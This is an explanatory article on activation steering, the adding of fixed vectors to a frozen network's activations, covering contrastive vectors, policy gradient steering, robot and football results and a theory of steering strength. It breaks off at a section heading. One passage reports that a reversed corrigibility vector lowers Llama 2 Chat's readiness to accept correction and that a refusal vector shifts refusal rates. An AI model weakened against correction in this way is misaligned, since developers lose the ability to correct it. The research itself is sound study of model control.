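# Removable control of a frozen AI policy at inference time: scaling, reversing and stacking added vectors

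## What a removable control on a frozen policy is

Activation steering changes how a trained neural network behaves by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal computations while it runs. The network's weights do not change. Most of the research concerns language models, where a developer may want a chat model to refuse more requests or flatter its users less, but the same operation applies to a chess network or a program that plays football. Its appeal is that the change is temporary. Retraining produces a new model, but a developer who adds a vector can weaken it, reverse it, combine it with others, or remove it to restore the original model.

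In reinforcement learning, a policy is a function that maps an observation o to probabilities over the next action a, written π(a | o). A language model is also a policy, where the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A frozen policy is a trained policy whose weights stay fixed while the control is in use.

Each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers called an activation, and h stands for the activation at one chosen layer. In GPT-2-XL, an early language model with 1.5 billion parameters, h holds 1,600 numbers for every token. Most work on language models takes h from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its result.

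An additive intervention replaces that activation during the forward pass:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, which the developer computed and stored in advance, and α is a single number that sets its strength. The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered activation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, liken such vectors to "virtual bias terms", because adding a constant vector has the same effect as an extra bias in the layer.

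Four operations follow from the formula. Scaling changes the size of α. Prompts have no close equivalent because, as Turner and colleagues observe, a token is either in the prompt or absent, while α can take any value. Reversing applies the same vector with a negative α, which pushes the policy away from its original behaviour in the opposite direction rather than restoring it. Stacking applies separately built vectors together, so that h becomes h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ when two vectors act at the same layer. Removing sets α to zero, which restores the original computation.

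### A two-action example

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, trained a small network to cross a grid in which an upper and a lower route both lead to the goal. Left alone, the policy took the upper route with probability 0.43 and the lower one with probability 0.57. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the policy makes a single choice between "up" and "down" with these probabilities, and that some vector raises the log-odds of "up" by 1 for each unit of strength. (The route probabilities are measured; the vector is invented for the example.)

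The log-odds of an action with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). For "up" they start at ln(0.43 / 0.57), which is −0.28. A strength of +1 raises them to 0.72, which is a probability of 0.67. A strength of −1 lowers them to −1.28, which is a probability of 0.22.

| Strength α | Log-odds of "up" | Probability of "up" | Probability of "down" | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
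| −1 | −1.28 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 0 | −0.28 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| +2 | 1.72 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

When v is added at the last hidden layer, equal increases in α change the log-odds by equal amounts because the network computes each action's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Adding αv therefore shifts the difference between the two scores, which is the log-odds, by α times a constant. If v is added earlier, nonlinear layers follow, so the steps may not be equal, and their size may also vary between observations.

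The last column of the table holds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For an original policy π and a steered policy π′ it is

D(π ‖ π′) = Σₐ π(a | o) ln [ π(a | o) / π′(a | o) ]

The sum is over all actions, and the natural logarithm gives the result in nats. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. At strength +1, the term for "up" is negative because "up" has become more likely. The positive term for "down" is larger, so the total is about 0.12 nats. The order of the two policies matters, and by convention the original comes first in this setting.

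KL divergence gives a common scale for controls whose vectors differ in length and act at different layers. A developer can set a policy-change budget, ε, as the average divergence a control may cause. Poupart and colleagues allowed each of their chess controls 0.1 nats, slightly less than either +1 or −1 causes in the example. They computed each control's strength from the Fisher curvature, a local measure of the policy's sensitivity.

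However, the measure does not distinguish intended changes from unintended ones. With only two actions, every change in probability is a change in the intended choice. If the policy had a third action, "wait", a vector that also made waiting more likely would use part of the budget on an unintended change, and the total would not show this. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step, so a small divergence does not prove that the right thing changed.

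### The contrastive vector and its history

The simplest steering vector comes from a subtraction. A developer records h on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that show its opposite, averages each set, and takes the difference:

v = (mean of h over positive examples) − (mean of h over negative examples)

Whatever the two sets share, such as their subject or format, appears in both averages and largely cancels. The remainder is a contrastive vector.

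Vector arithmetic of this kind is older than its use in language models. Turner and colleagues trace it to image generators, where researchers had found a direction that adds a smile to a face, and to word embeddings, where adding and subtracting word vectors solves some analogies. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) also include the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit in a text-generating network whose value researchers could fix to make the text positive or negative. By 2022, Subramani and colleagues had extracted steering vectors from a frozen language model, but Turner and colleagues note that each new vector needed its own run of gradient descent.

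Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, removed the need for the optimisation. It uses one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The developer pads them to the same number of tokens, runs each through the model, records the activations at one layer and subtracts the second set from the first. When a user's prompt arrives, the method multiplies this stored difference by a coefficient, adds it to the activations at the start of the prompt, and lets the forward pass continue. In GPT-2-XL, with a vector made from "weddings" minus a blank space, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words at the best layer, compared with about 2% without the vector.

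A vector made from a single pair of prompts captures the incidental features of those two prompts along with the concept. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023; conference version 2024), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter for the behaviour and the other with the letter for its opposite. They recorded the activation at the answer letter, took the mean difference across pairs, and added it at every token position after the user's prompt. They also scaled the vectors for their seven behaviours to a common length, so that a strength of 1 would mean the same size of push for each.

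Activations at the answer letter "A" differ from those at "B" whatever the question, so a dataset in which the positive answer was always "A" would yield a vector for the letter rather than the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues therefore checked whether activations also separated by behaviour, and found that they began to about a third of the way through the network. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's conversational model, the separation for refusal appeared abruptly at layer 10, and steering worked best around layer 13.

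They tested scaling and reversing on the 13-billion-parameter version by measuring the average probability of the answer that matched each behaviour on 50 held-out questions. For corrigibility, a readiness to accept correction or modification by developers, the probability was 0.45 at strength −1, 0.57 with no intervention and 0.83 at +1. It rose with strength, as intended, but adding the vector changed it about twice as much as subtracting it. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the probabilities were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60. Subtracting the vector reduced sycophancy, but adding it also reduced it slightly, which shows that a contrastive vector with a sensible name and dataset can still fail in one direction.

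The usual explanation for why adding a vector in the middle of a computation produces more than noise is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode many high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering needs only a weak form of this hypothesis, in which the structure may be approximate or local so long as additions have predictable effects somewhere in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a steering vector by the same addition and gives the same mean difference as a popular way to build one. It cautions that a direction found with one model, task or set of inputs may not carry over to another. It also cautions that a successful intervention is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but does not explain how the network produces it.

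### Other places to add something

An activation is only one of the points at which a developer can add a correction to a trained policy.

| Where the addition enters | What changes | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | h ← h + αv | Set α to zero |
| Output scores | A chosen amount is added to the score of each action before the scores become probabilities | Stop adding it |
| The action itself | A residual policy adds a learned correction to the action of an existing controller | Send the controller's own action |
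| Weights, by a task vector | θ(α) = θ₀ + ατ, where τ is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights θ₀ | Restore θ₀ |
| Weights, by a low-rank adapter | The product of two narrow matrices is added to a weight matrix | Detach the adapter |

In the two-action example, adding 1 to the score of "up" has exactly the same effect as adding the vector at strength +1. For more complex behaviour, the two methods are no longer equivalent. A fixed addition to output scores can make the token "wedding" more likely everywhere, whereas a vector added earlier passes through the later layers and can favour different words in different sentences. Residual policies are used mainly in robotics, where actions are quantities such as joint velocities that can be corrected by small amounts, unlike discrete actions such as chess moves.

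Developers must fine-tune a model before they can compute a task vector, which is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights. They can then scale, negate and add it much as they would a steering vector. Low-rank adapters also need training, but developers store far fewer numbers than for a full set of weight differences. While either is active, the policy computes with different weights, so restoring the original policy depends on keeping the original weights or keeping the adapter separate from them.

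### Six goals that pull against each other

A good removable control has to produce the intended effect and should have few side effects, meaning changes in behaviours other than the target. Its effect should vary predictably with the strength α, so that a larger α gives more of the behaviour and a negative one gives less. It should work alongside other controls, including prompts and other vectors, and take few resources to build, store and run. When the developer switches it off, the original policy should return. Ostermann and colleagues use similar criteria to compare all forms of model adaptation, and remark that researchers rarely measure directly whether adaptations can be reversed or combined.

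The intended effect and the side effects are hard to separate because every later layer works from the same h. Adding v also affects whatever else those layers compute, and raising α enlarges both kinds of effect. In 2023, Turner and colleagues steered OPT, a language model from Meta, to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone. The success rate rose from 0.175 to 0.432, but a measure of disfluency also rose, from about 9 to 24.

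*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, also found that effect and damage generally grew together with strength. It tested 23 methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, scoring how clearly each answer expressed a target concept and measuring damage to fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other qualities. No activation-steering method had a stronger effect than the best prompting baseline without more side effects overall. Both models are small by current standards, and the overall score depends on how one weighs the separate kinds of damage. But a prompt also leaves the model's weights unchanged and is just as easy to remove, so steering has no advantage over prompting in either respect.

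The effect of a given strength α is hard to predict because the same v is added whatever the input. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that contrastive activation addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. The same α can therefore produce different amounts of the behaviour on different prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed strength did too little on some inputs and too much on others. Developers mostly choose the strength by trial and error, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). A strength high enough for the inputs that are hardest to steer will then be too high for the rest.

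Combined controls can interfere with each other, since a side effect of one may change the behaviour that another is meant to govern. Comparing the directions of the vectors beforehand does little to predict this. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, across 67 behaviours on three language models, similarity between directions explains at most 23% of the observed coupling. Combining vectors with prompts has had mixed results. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that a system prompt asking for corrigibility raised the corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the corrigibility vector raised it further to 0.93. With a prompt that asked for refusals, adding the refusal vector lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.92.

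The main advantage of the plain contrastive vector is that it takes little computation and storage. Panickssery and colleagues built one for the 7-billion-parameter model in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two. The difference in storage can be much larger. In experiments by Poupart and colleagues on a small chess network, three controls took up 1,152 numbers as added vectors, 46,080 as low-rank adapters and 663,552 as full weight differences. But the quicker construction has a drawback, because in tests by Yang and colleagues, methods that learned their intervention by optimisation tended to balance effect and damage better than those that only computed it from recorded activations.

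The return to the original policy is the easiest of the six to obtain with an added vector, but preserving it limits what the developer can do about the other five. Retraining the later layers to tolerate a strong vector, for example, might reduce the damage, but the policy would no longer be frozen, and setting α to zero would no longer restore the original. The developer can adjust only the vector, where it is added, and its strength. Yang and colleagues see the adjustable strength as the main reason to keep using activation steering despite how well prompts perform, because a developer willing to accept the accompanying damage can get stronger effects.

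## Turning scored behaviour into a vector

To build a contrastive vector, a developer needs examples of a behaviour and of its opposite. For a policy that acts over many steps, the developer may only have a score for each run, such as the number of passes a football team completed, without knowing which actions produced it. Policy gradient steering, which Poupart and colleagues introduced in July 2026, turns such scores into a steering vector. Its central calculation comes from REINFORCE, a 1992 reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when good results follow them. REINFORCE normally uses this calculation to update the policy's weights, but policy gradient steering keeps the weights fixed and uses it to find one vector to add to an activation.

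### From scores to a stored offset

The developer starts with a set of trajectories, each the record of one run: the first observation, the policy's action, the next observation, and so on. The developer then scores every step with a temporary reward r. This reward can be anything the developer can compute from the record, and it need not resemble the reward used to train the policy.

An action's consequences often come later than the action, so the reward at a single step says little about whether the action was a good one. The method therefore assigns each action a return, which sums the rewards from that step to the end of the run:

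Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much credit an action gets for later rewards. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 later rewards count in full. At γ = 0.5, a reward three steps later counts for an eighth of its value.

The developer then subtracts a baseline b(oₜ), an estimate of the usual return. A positive remainder means the action preceded a higher return than usual. The baseline can be as simple as the average return in the batch. It may depend on the observation but not on the action.

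The next factor is the gradient ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ), a vector with the same number of entries as h. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action changes as the corresponding entry of h increases. Adding a small multiple of this gradient to h makes the action more likely, and subtracting it makes the action less likely. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the layers above h.

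The steering vector is an average over all recorded decisions:

v = mean of ρₜ (Gₜ − b(oₜ)) ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Each action with a better return than usual adds its gradient to the vector v, and each action with a worse return subtracts its gradient. The developer stores v and adds αv at every later step, whatever the observation, choosing α from validation runs or from a limit on how much the policy may change. Because the vector acts as a bias, this amounts to one REINFORCE step that changes only that bias. The gradients come from the unmodified policy, so they give a good direction for a small push but may be wrong for a large one.

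The remaining factor, ρₜ, is the ratio π(aₜ | oₜ) / μ(aₜ | oₜ), where μ is the policy that produced the trajectories. It equals 1 when the frozen policy produced them itself. If μ chose an action with probability 0.5 and the frozen policy would choose it with probability 0.1, the ratio is 0.2 and the action counts for a fifth as much. This corrects for how often μ takes each action in a given situation, but not for how often μ gets into that situation. For example, a football team that passes well reaches positions where passing is easy, and another team may hardly ever reach them. The ratio also does not correct the part of the return that depends on μ's later actions. For these reasons, Poupart and colleagues call this version of the method approximate.

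### Why a contrast misses the decision

The gridworld from the two-action example shows what the gradient adds. The start square is on the left, the goal is on the right, and the upper and lower routes both take at least four moves. The network had learned only to reach the goal, so Poupart and colleagues introduced a temporary reward of +1 for arriving by the upper route and −1 for arriving by the lower one.

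The network is feed-forward, so it has no memory and computes h from the current observation alone. At the start square, where the routes divide, the observation is the same whether the run will go up or down, so h is the same too. The contrast between the two runs at that square is therefore zero.

The two actions have different gradients, however. Suppose again that the policy chooses only between "up", with probability 0.43, and "down", with probability 0.57, and that h is the last hidden layer. Let d be the weights that compute the score of "up" minus those that compute the score of "down". Adding d to h then makes "up" more likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to h is 0.57d for "up" and −0.43d for "down".

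| Demonstration | Activation at the fork | Return | Gradient of the chosen action | Return × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper route | h | +1 | 0.57d | 0.57d |
| Lower route | h | −1 | −0.43d | 0.43d |

Both demonstrations push towards "up", one by rewarding it and the other by penalising "down", and their average is 0.5d. The policy goes up 43% of the time and down 57% of the time, so its average gradient is 0.43 × 0.57d − 0.57 × 0.43d = 0. Subtracting the same baseline from every return therefore leaves the expected vector unchanged, but it can reduce the noise in a small sample.

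In practice, a contrastive vector for this task is not exactly zero, because the developer averages activations over whole runs, and the runs pass through different squares after the fork. But the resulting difference reflects where the policy has gone and does not encode an instruction to go there. On the upper route, the policy mostly moves right and then down to the goal, so there is no reason to expect a vector that makes the fork resemble those squares to favour "up".

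### Two more elaborate baselines

Poupart and colleagues also tested two methods that use the same kind of labelled activations in more complicated ways. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, proposed K-Steering (K-Steer for short), which trains a small neural network to recognise behaviours from activations. While the policy runs, the method computes how the classifier's loss L depends on the current activation and moves the activation to reduce it:

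h ← h − α∇ₕL

The correction changes with h, so there is no fixed vector to store. Oozeer and colleagues designed the method to combine several tones or debating styles in language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On that task, a separate classifier scored it higher than contrastive addition for every model and number of targets, but a language-model judge gave the same result as the classifier in only 10 of 15 comparisons.

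K-Steering differentiates through the classifier to find how to make h look more like the labelled examples, while policy gradient steering differentiates through the policy itself to find how to make an action more likely. At the fork, the classifier receives identical activations with opposite labels, so it can't learn anything from them.

The other method comes from robotics. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, replaced the added vector with a filter. From the covariance matrix R of a set of activations, COAST computes a matrix called a conceptor:

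C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and a is a setting called the aperture. The conceptor passes directions in which the activations vary widely almost unchanged and shrinks the others towards zero. COAST fits one conceptor to successful runs and another to failed ones, then combines them into a matrix C* that keeps directions prominent in success and not in failure. While the robot acts, the method replaces h with a blend of itself and its filtered version:

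h ← (1 − β)h + βC*h

Miao and colleagues tested COAST on π0.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements, using 15 runs per task to fit the method and 30 to test it. On ten simulated household tasks, COAST raised the average success rate from 43% to 80%, while contrastive addition raised it by only 4 percentage points. The researchers used an early checkpoint of the policy because the fully trained one failed too rarely to supply examples of failure.

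### Results in the gridworld

Poupart and colleagues fitted each method to 20 runs of the frozen policy, and then again to just two demonstrations, one per route. The "upper" columns below give the probability of taking the upper route when that was the goal, and the "lower" columns give the probability of taking the lower route when the goal was reversed. The spreads are standard deviations over five fits with different random seeds.

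| Method | Upper, 20 runs | Lower, 20 runs | Upper, 2 demonstrations | Lower, 2 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| Random vector | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.08 | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.08 |
| Contrastive addition | 0.41 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| COAST | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
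| K-Steer | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.59 ± 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 ± 0.13 | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.86 ± 0.11 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.08 |

Contrastive addition and K-Steer did no better than a random vector. COAST made the two routes almost equally likely whichever one it was meant to favour. Policy gradient steering worked in both directions, and worked just as well with only two demonstrations. Fine-tuning with 20 runs had a stronger effect, especially towards the lower route, but its results varied more between seeds when steering towards the upper route.

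Policy gradient steering acted on both hidden layers, while the three activation baselines acted only on the second. This difference does not explain the gap, because in a separate series policy gradient steering reached 0.81 when restricted to the second layer, against 0.86 with both. A poor choice of strength does not explain it either, since Poupart and colleagues tuned α for every method on validation runs. However, they had to adapt the baselines to a much smaller network than those they were designed for, so the results support the argument about the fork better than they support any general ranking of methods.

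The vector was also less selective than it appears from the route probabilities. With the version fitted to two demonstrations, the probability of "up" rose from 0.42 to 0.73 at the fork, as intended, but it also rose from 0.05 to 0.19 at the last square of the upper route, where the right move is down to the goal. The log-odds of "up" against "down" increased by about 1.6 at both squares, so the vector acted much like a fixed bonus for moving up. The average path grew only from 4.36 to 4.51 moves, because wasted moves add little to its length in such a small grid.

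Other interventions, such as ReFT and LoRA, can be trained on the same temporary reward. ReFT leaves the weights unchanged and learns a low-rank change to the activations. LoRA is the standard low-rank adapter. Poupart and colleagues compared them at the same policy-change budget of 0.1 nats.

| Method | Updates | Stored numbers | Probability of the upper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 3 | 66 | 0.77 ± 0.07 |
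| LoRA | 3 | 76 | 0.75 ± 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 484 | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| Policy gradient steering | 1 | 32 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |

The differences in behaviour are about as large as the spreads, so policy gradient steering's main advantage here is needing less storage and fewer updates. Repeating the update did not help, as the upper-route probability was 0.86 after one, three or five updates and 0.85 after ten. More data did not steadily improve the result either. The probability was 0.86 with 16 runs, 0.72 with 32 and 0.85 with 64.

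### How far the contrastive failure reaches

The contrast is zero at the fork when the examples reach the decision with identical inputs and the network computes h from those inputs alone. If either condition fails, the contrast can be informative before the decision.

Contrastive steering can work even on a feed-forward policy when the observations differ. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They built steering vectors by combining activations from separate forward passes. The activations depended on the maze layout and the positions of the cheese and the agent, so moving the cheese changed h before the agent moved. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese. Replacing those channels' values with values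 from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

Robot runs are less uniform than runs through a gridworld. The simulated kitchens in which Miao and colleagues tested some of their policies change layout, objects and lighting between episodes, so a run that will fail may look different from a successful one as early as the first image. Several of the policies also produce a movement by refining random noise in stages, and activations recorded during that process may already carry information about the movement. These differences may explain why success and failure labels helped with the robot policies but were useless in the gridworld.

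Contrastive addition has nevertheless been weak on robots. *RoboIRS* (2026) found that it did better on a few tasks but had a lower average success rate than steering along a direction from a trained classifier. Miao and colleagues attribute its small gains in their own tests to success and failure differing along several directions at once, which one mean difference captures only in part. This problem is separate from the zero at the fork.

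In a language model, each activation depends on all the text so far. A prompt for a cheerful answer and a prompt for a gloomy one produce different activations at the last token before the reply. The difference between these activations can therefore contain information about how the model will reply.

However, the history does not help when it is the same in both examples. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice pairs that differ only in the answer letter, so a contrast one token earlier would be zero. They took their vectors from the letter, after the choice. These vectors steered Llama 2 Chat, although by analogy with the gridworld they should have failed.

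In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, changing only which activations they used to build the vector. Vectors built from the last token of a prompt that requested a behaviour, before any answer, had an average success rate of 48%. Vectors built from activations averaged over answers that displayed the behaviour, without the prompt, succeeded 20% of the time. Averaging over the prompt and answer together gave 43%.

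They argue that text showing a behaviour often also prepares more of it. In a cheerful answer, the activation at each word reflects the cheerfulness so far and helps to produce the next cheerful word. To separate showing from preparing, they used tasks such as supplying an antonym, in which the behaviour is over once the answer appears. Activations read after the answer steered far less well than those read before it. When they also removed the prompt-and-answer vectors' component along a direction measured before the behaviour, success fell from 0.52 to 0.31 in Gemma 2 and from 0.53 to 0.33 in Qwen2.5. Much of those vectors' effect therefore came from information about a behaviour still to come.

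An answer letter may work for the same reason, since a model that has just written "A" might next explain or act on that choice. Ye and colleagues did not test this case directly. Their success rates, judged by another language model, are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so they are more useful for comparing sources than for predicting results in a deployed system. Still, they suggest that the gridworld is an extreme case of a wider problem. Activations from before a decision usually steer language models better than activations from after it, although both can work.

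### Reward-trained vectors on larger models

Poupart and colleagues did not test policy gradient steering on a language model. The nearest evidence comes from studies that train added vectors over many updates. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one vector at the end of every layer and trained only these vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as with training all its weights. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, the vectors raised accuracy from 29.3% to 79.9%, while full training reached 86.5%.

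Some of these gains may come from learning the required format. The reward counted an answer only if the model put it inside a particular mark-up command, and one base model's score rose from below 1% to 74%. Part of the mechanism is also simple. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), found that the last-layer vector acted mostly on the first word of the reply, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely.

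Studies outside language have found similar results. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), vectors trained by reinforcement learning on a frozen image generator improved it more than training its weights did. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how reinforcement learning had shifted the activations of a π0.5 robot policy, then added those shifts to the original policy. At the best strength, this recovered between 50% and 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning on three sets of tasks.

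An added vector can thus hold much of what a model learns through reinforcement learning. These experiments don't show that a single averaged gradient would produce such a vector, because they all used longer training and many vectors at once, across layers or stages of computation.

### Passing in simulated football

Football is the hardest test of policy gradient steering so far, because many players contribute to each outcome. Poupart and colleagues took four trained teams for the simulator Google Research Football and tried to change how often the teams passed, regained the ball or took a shot. The main comparison used group_pressure, a team that presses its opponents and rarely passes. Each method had the same budget of 0.1 nats and learned from full matches in which the team played against itself.

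| Method | Passes attempted | Passes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.8 ± 7.7 | 6.0 ± 4.6 |
| Random vector | 17.8 ± 11.5 | 5.6 ± 6.6 |
| ReFT | 26.0 ± 13.1 | 16.0 ± 13.5 |
| LoRA | 56.4 ± 23.8 | 32.0 ± 17.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 ± 11.9 | 4.8 ± 6.5 |
| Policy gradient steering | 64.0 ± 31.0 | 29.8 ± 16.0 |

Completed passes rose about fivefold with policy gradient steering, close to the result with LoRA. The team attempted more passes but still completed about 47% of them. The standard deviations over matches are more than half as large as the averages for both steering and LoRA, so the small difference between them means little. Fine-tuning had no visible effect, although it had been the strongest method in the gridworld. Poupart and colleagues fitted three versions of the vector, each on matches against a different team, and all three increased the average number of completed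 passes against every team they tried.

The number of completed passes depended heavily on how the method assigned credit. With one match of data and γ = 0.25, the team completed 29.8 passes, compared with 7.4 for the unmodified team in the same series. With γ = 0 it completed 8.8, and with γ at 0.9 or above the average was never more than 9.0. A pass takes a few steps to arrive, so γ = 0 probably credits whatever the players were doing when the ball was received. A high γ spreads credit over many actions unrelated to the pass. The baseline had made no difference in the gridworld, but here subtracting the average return for each type of player raised the number of completed passes from 15.2 to between 25.6 and 27.8.

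The results were much less favourable when Poupart and colleagues extended the test to all four teams. They fitted vectors once on each team's own matches and once on demonstrations from the team strongest in the target behaviour, which for passing was defensive_passer.

| Team | Unmodified | Vector from own matches | Vector from defensive_passer |
|---|---|---|---|
| defensive_passer | 116.0 ± 28.0 | 133.6 ± 70.3 | – |
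| flank_pass | 70.2 ± 14.8 | 28.2 ± 14.3 | 53.0 ± 16.3 |
| group_pressure | 6.0 ± 4.6 | 12.0 ± 10.0 | 7.8 ± 5.3 |
| offensive_passer | 49.2 ± 21.5 | 64.4 ± 24.3 | 49.0 ± 15.8 |

The largest change relative to its spread was in the wrong direction. A vector meant to increase passing cut flank_pass's completed passes from 70.2 to 28.2 when it came from the team's own matches, and to 53.0 when it came from defensive_passer. Results for regaining the ball and shooting were no more reliable. Across all three behaviours and both data sources, the average moved in the intended direction in only nine of 21 combinations.

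The group_pressure result also depended on how the data were collected. The team completed 12.0 passes in this series and 29.8 in the main comparison, although both vectors came from its own matches. Demonstrations by defensive_passer raised the team's total to only 7.8 in this series. In a separate test, demonstrations that defensive_passer had recorded while playing against group_pressure raised the team's total from 9.0 to 48.2. Without the off-policy ratio ρₜ, the total in that test was 37.2, a difference smaller than the variation between matches.

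Poupart and colleagues conclude that choosing the data is a central difficulty when several agents act together. The gradient depends on the action the policy chose, unlike a contrast at the fork. But it can still assign credit to the wrong action or be computed from situations the steered team seldom meets. The failure with flank_pass appeared only when the team played new matches with the vector switched on.

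## How behaviour changes as the strength rises

The gradient used in policy gradient steering is reliable only for small pushes, and the difference of means used to build a contrastive vector can't be used to determine how large a push is needed to produce the behaviour. In the two-action example, raising α could only make "up" more likely. But a language model has thousands of possible tokens, so a word that the vector promotes can become more likely at a low strength and less likely at a higher one.

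### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau analysed this behaviour mathematically in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, which they describe as the first theoretical treatment. They replaced the language model with a much simpler one, whose vocabulary is divided into concepts that share no tokens, such as lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has a fixed probability of following a context from its own concept, and a lower fixed probability of following any other context.

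The model stores a freely adjustable vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the score of every possible next token. There are no further layers, so steering changes the scores in direct proportion to α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the model reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed list of words.

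The steering vector is the usual difference of means, with contexts of the target concept as positive examples. Under these assumptions, the probability of a token z in a given context becomes

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(αM(z))

Here p(z) is the original probability of token z, and ∝ means that the results must still be divided by their sum to add up to 1. M(z) is the average log-probability of token z after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. M(z) is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

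Suppose a developer steers towards joy in a context with four possible next tokens: "joyful" with M = 2, "happy" with M = 1, "the" with M = 0 and "sad" with M = −1. The formula gives the following results for invented starting probabilities.

| Strength α | "joyful" | "happy" | "the" | "sad" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
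| 1 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

As the strength α rises, a token becomes more likely while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and less likely once the average passes it. The average rises because increasing α moves probability towards tokens with high M. It passes the M of "the" just below α = 0.5 and that of "happy" just above α = 2. It never reaches the M of "joyful", which is the highest, so "joyful" keeps becoming more likely. "Sad" has the lowest M and becomes less likely from the start.

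Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally in their model. Every token has a single peak, except those with the highest or lowest M. Off-target tokens peak at lower strengths than target tokens, so over some range of strengths, unrelated words become less likely while words for the target concept become more likely. The peaks also shift with context, which suggests that no single α will suit every prompt.

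The probability of the target concept as a whole, shown in the last column, always increases with α along an S-shaped curve. A concept whose tokens all have a lower M than the rest of the vocabulary becomes steadily less likely. According to the paper's text, a concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest values of M returns to its original probability at extreme strengths, but the paper's formula gives a probability of zero.

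The third result concerns cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For small α, the increase in cross-entropy is approximately

½ α² × (variance of M)

with the variance averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α, because a perfectly trained model has no room to improve in either direction. Any steering therefore makes general prediction worse, and doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the loss. In this idealised model, the increase is also equal to the average KL divergence of the steered policy from the original, which is the quantity that a policy-change budget limits.

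### The limit of very large strengths

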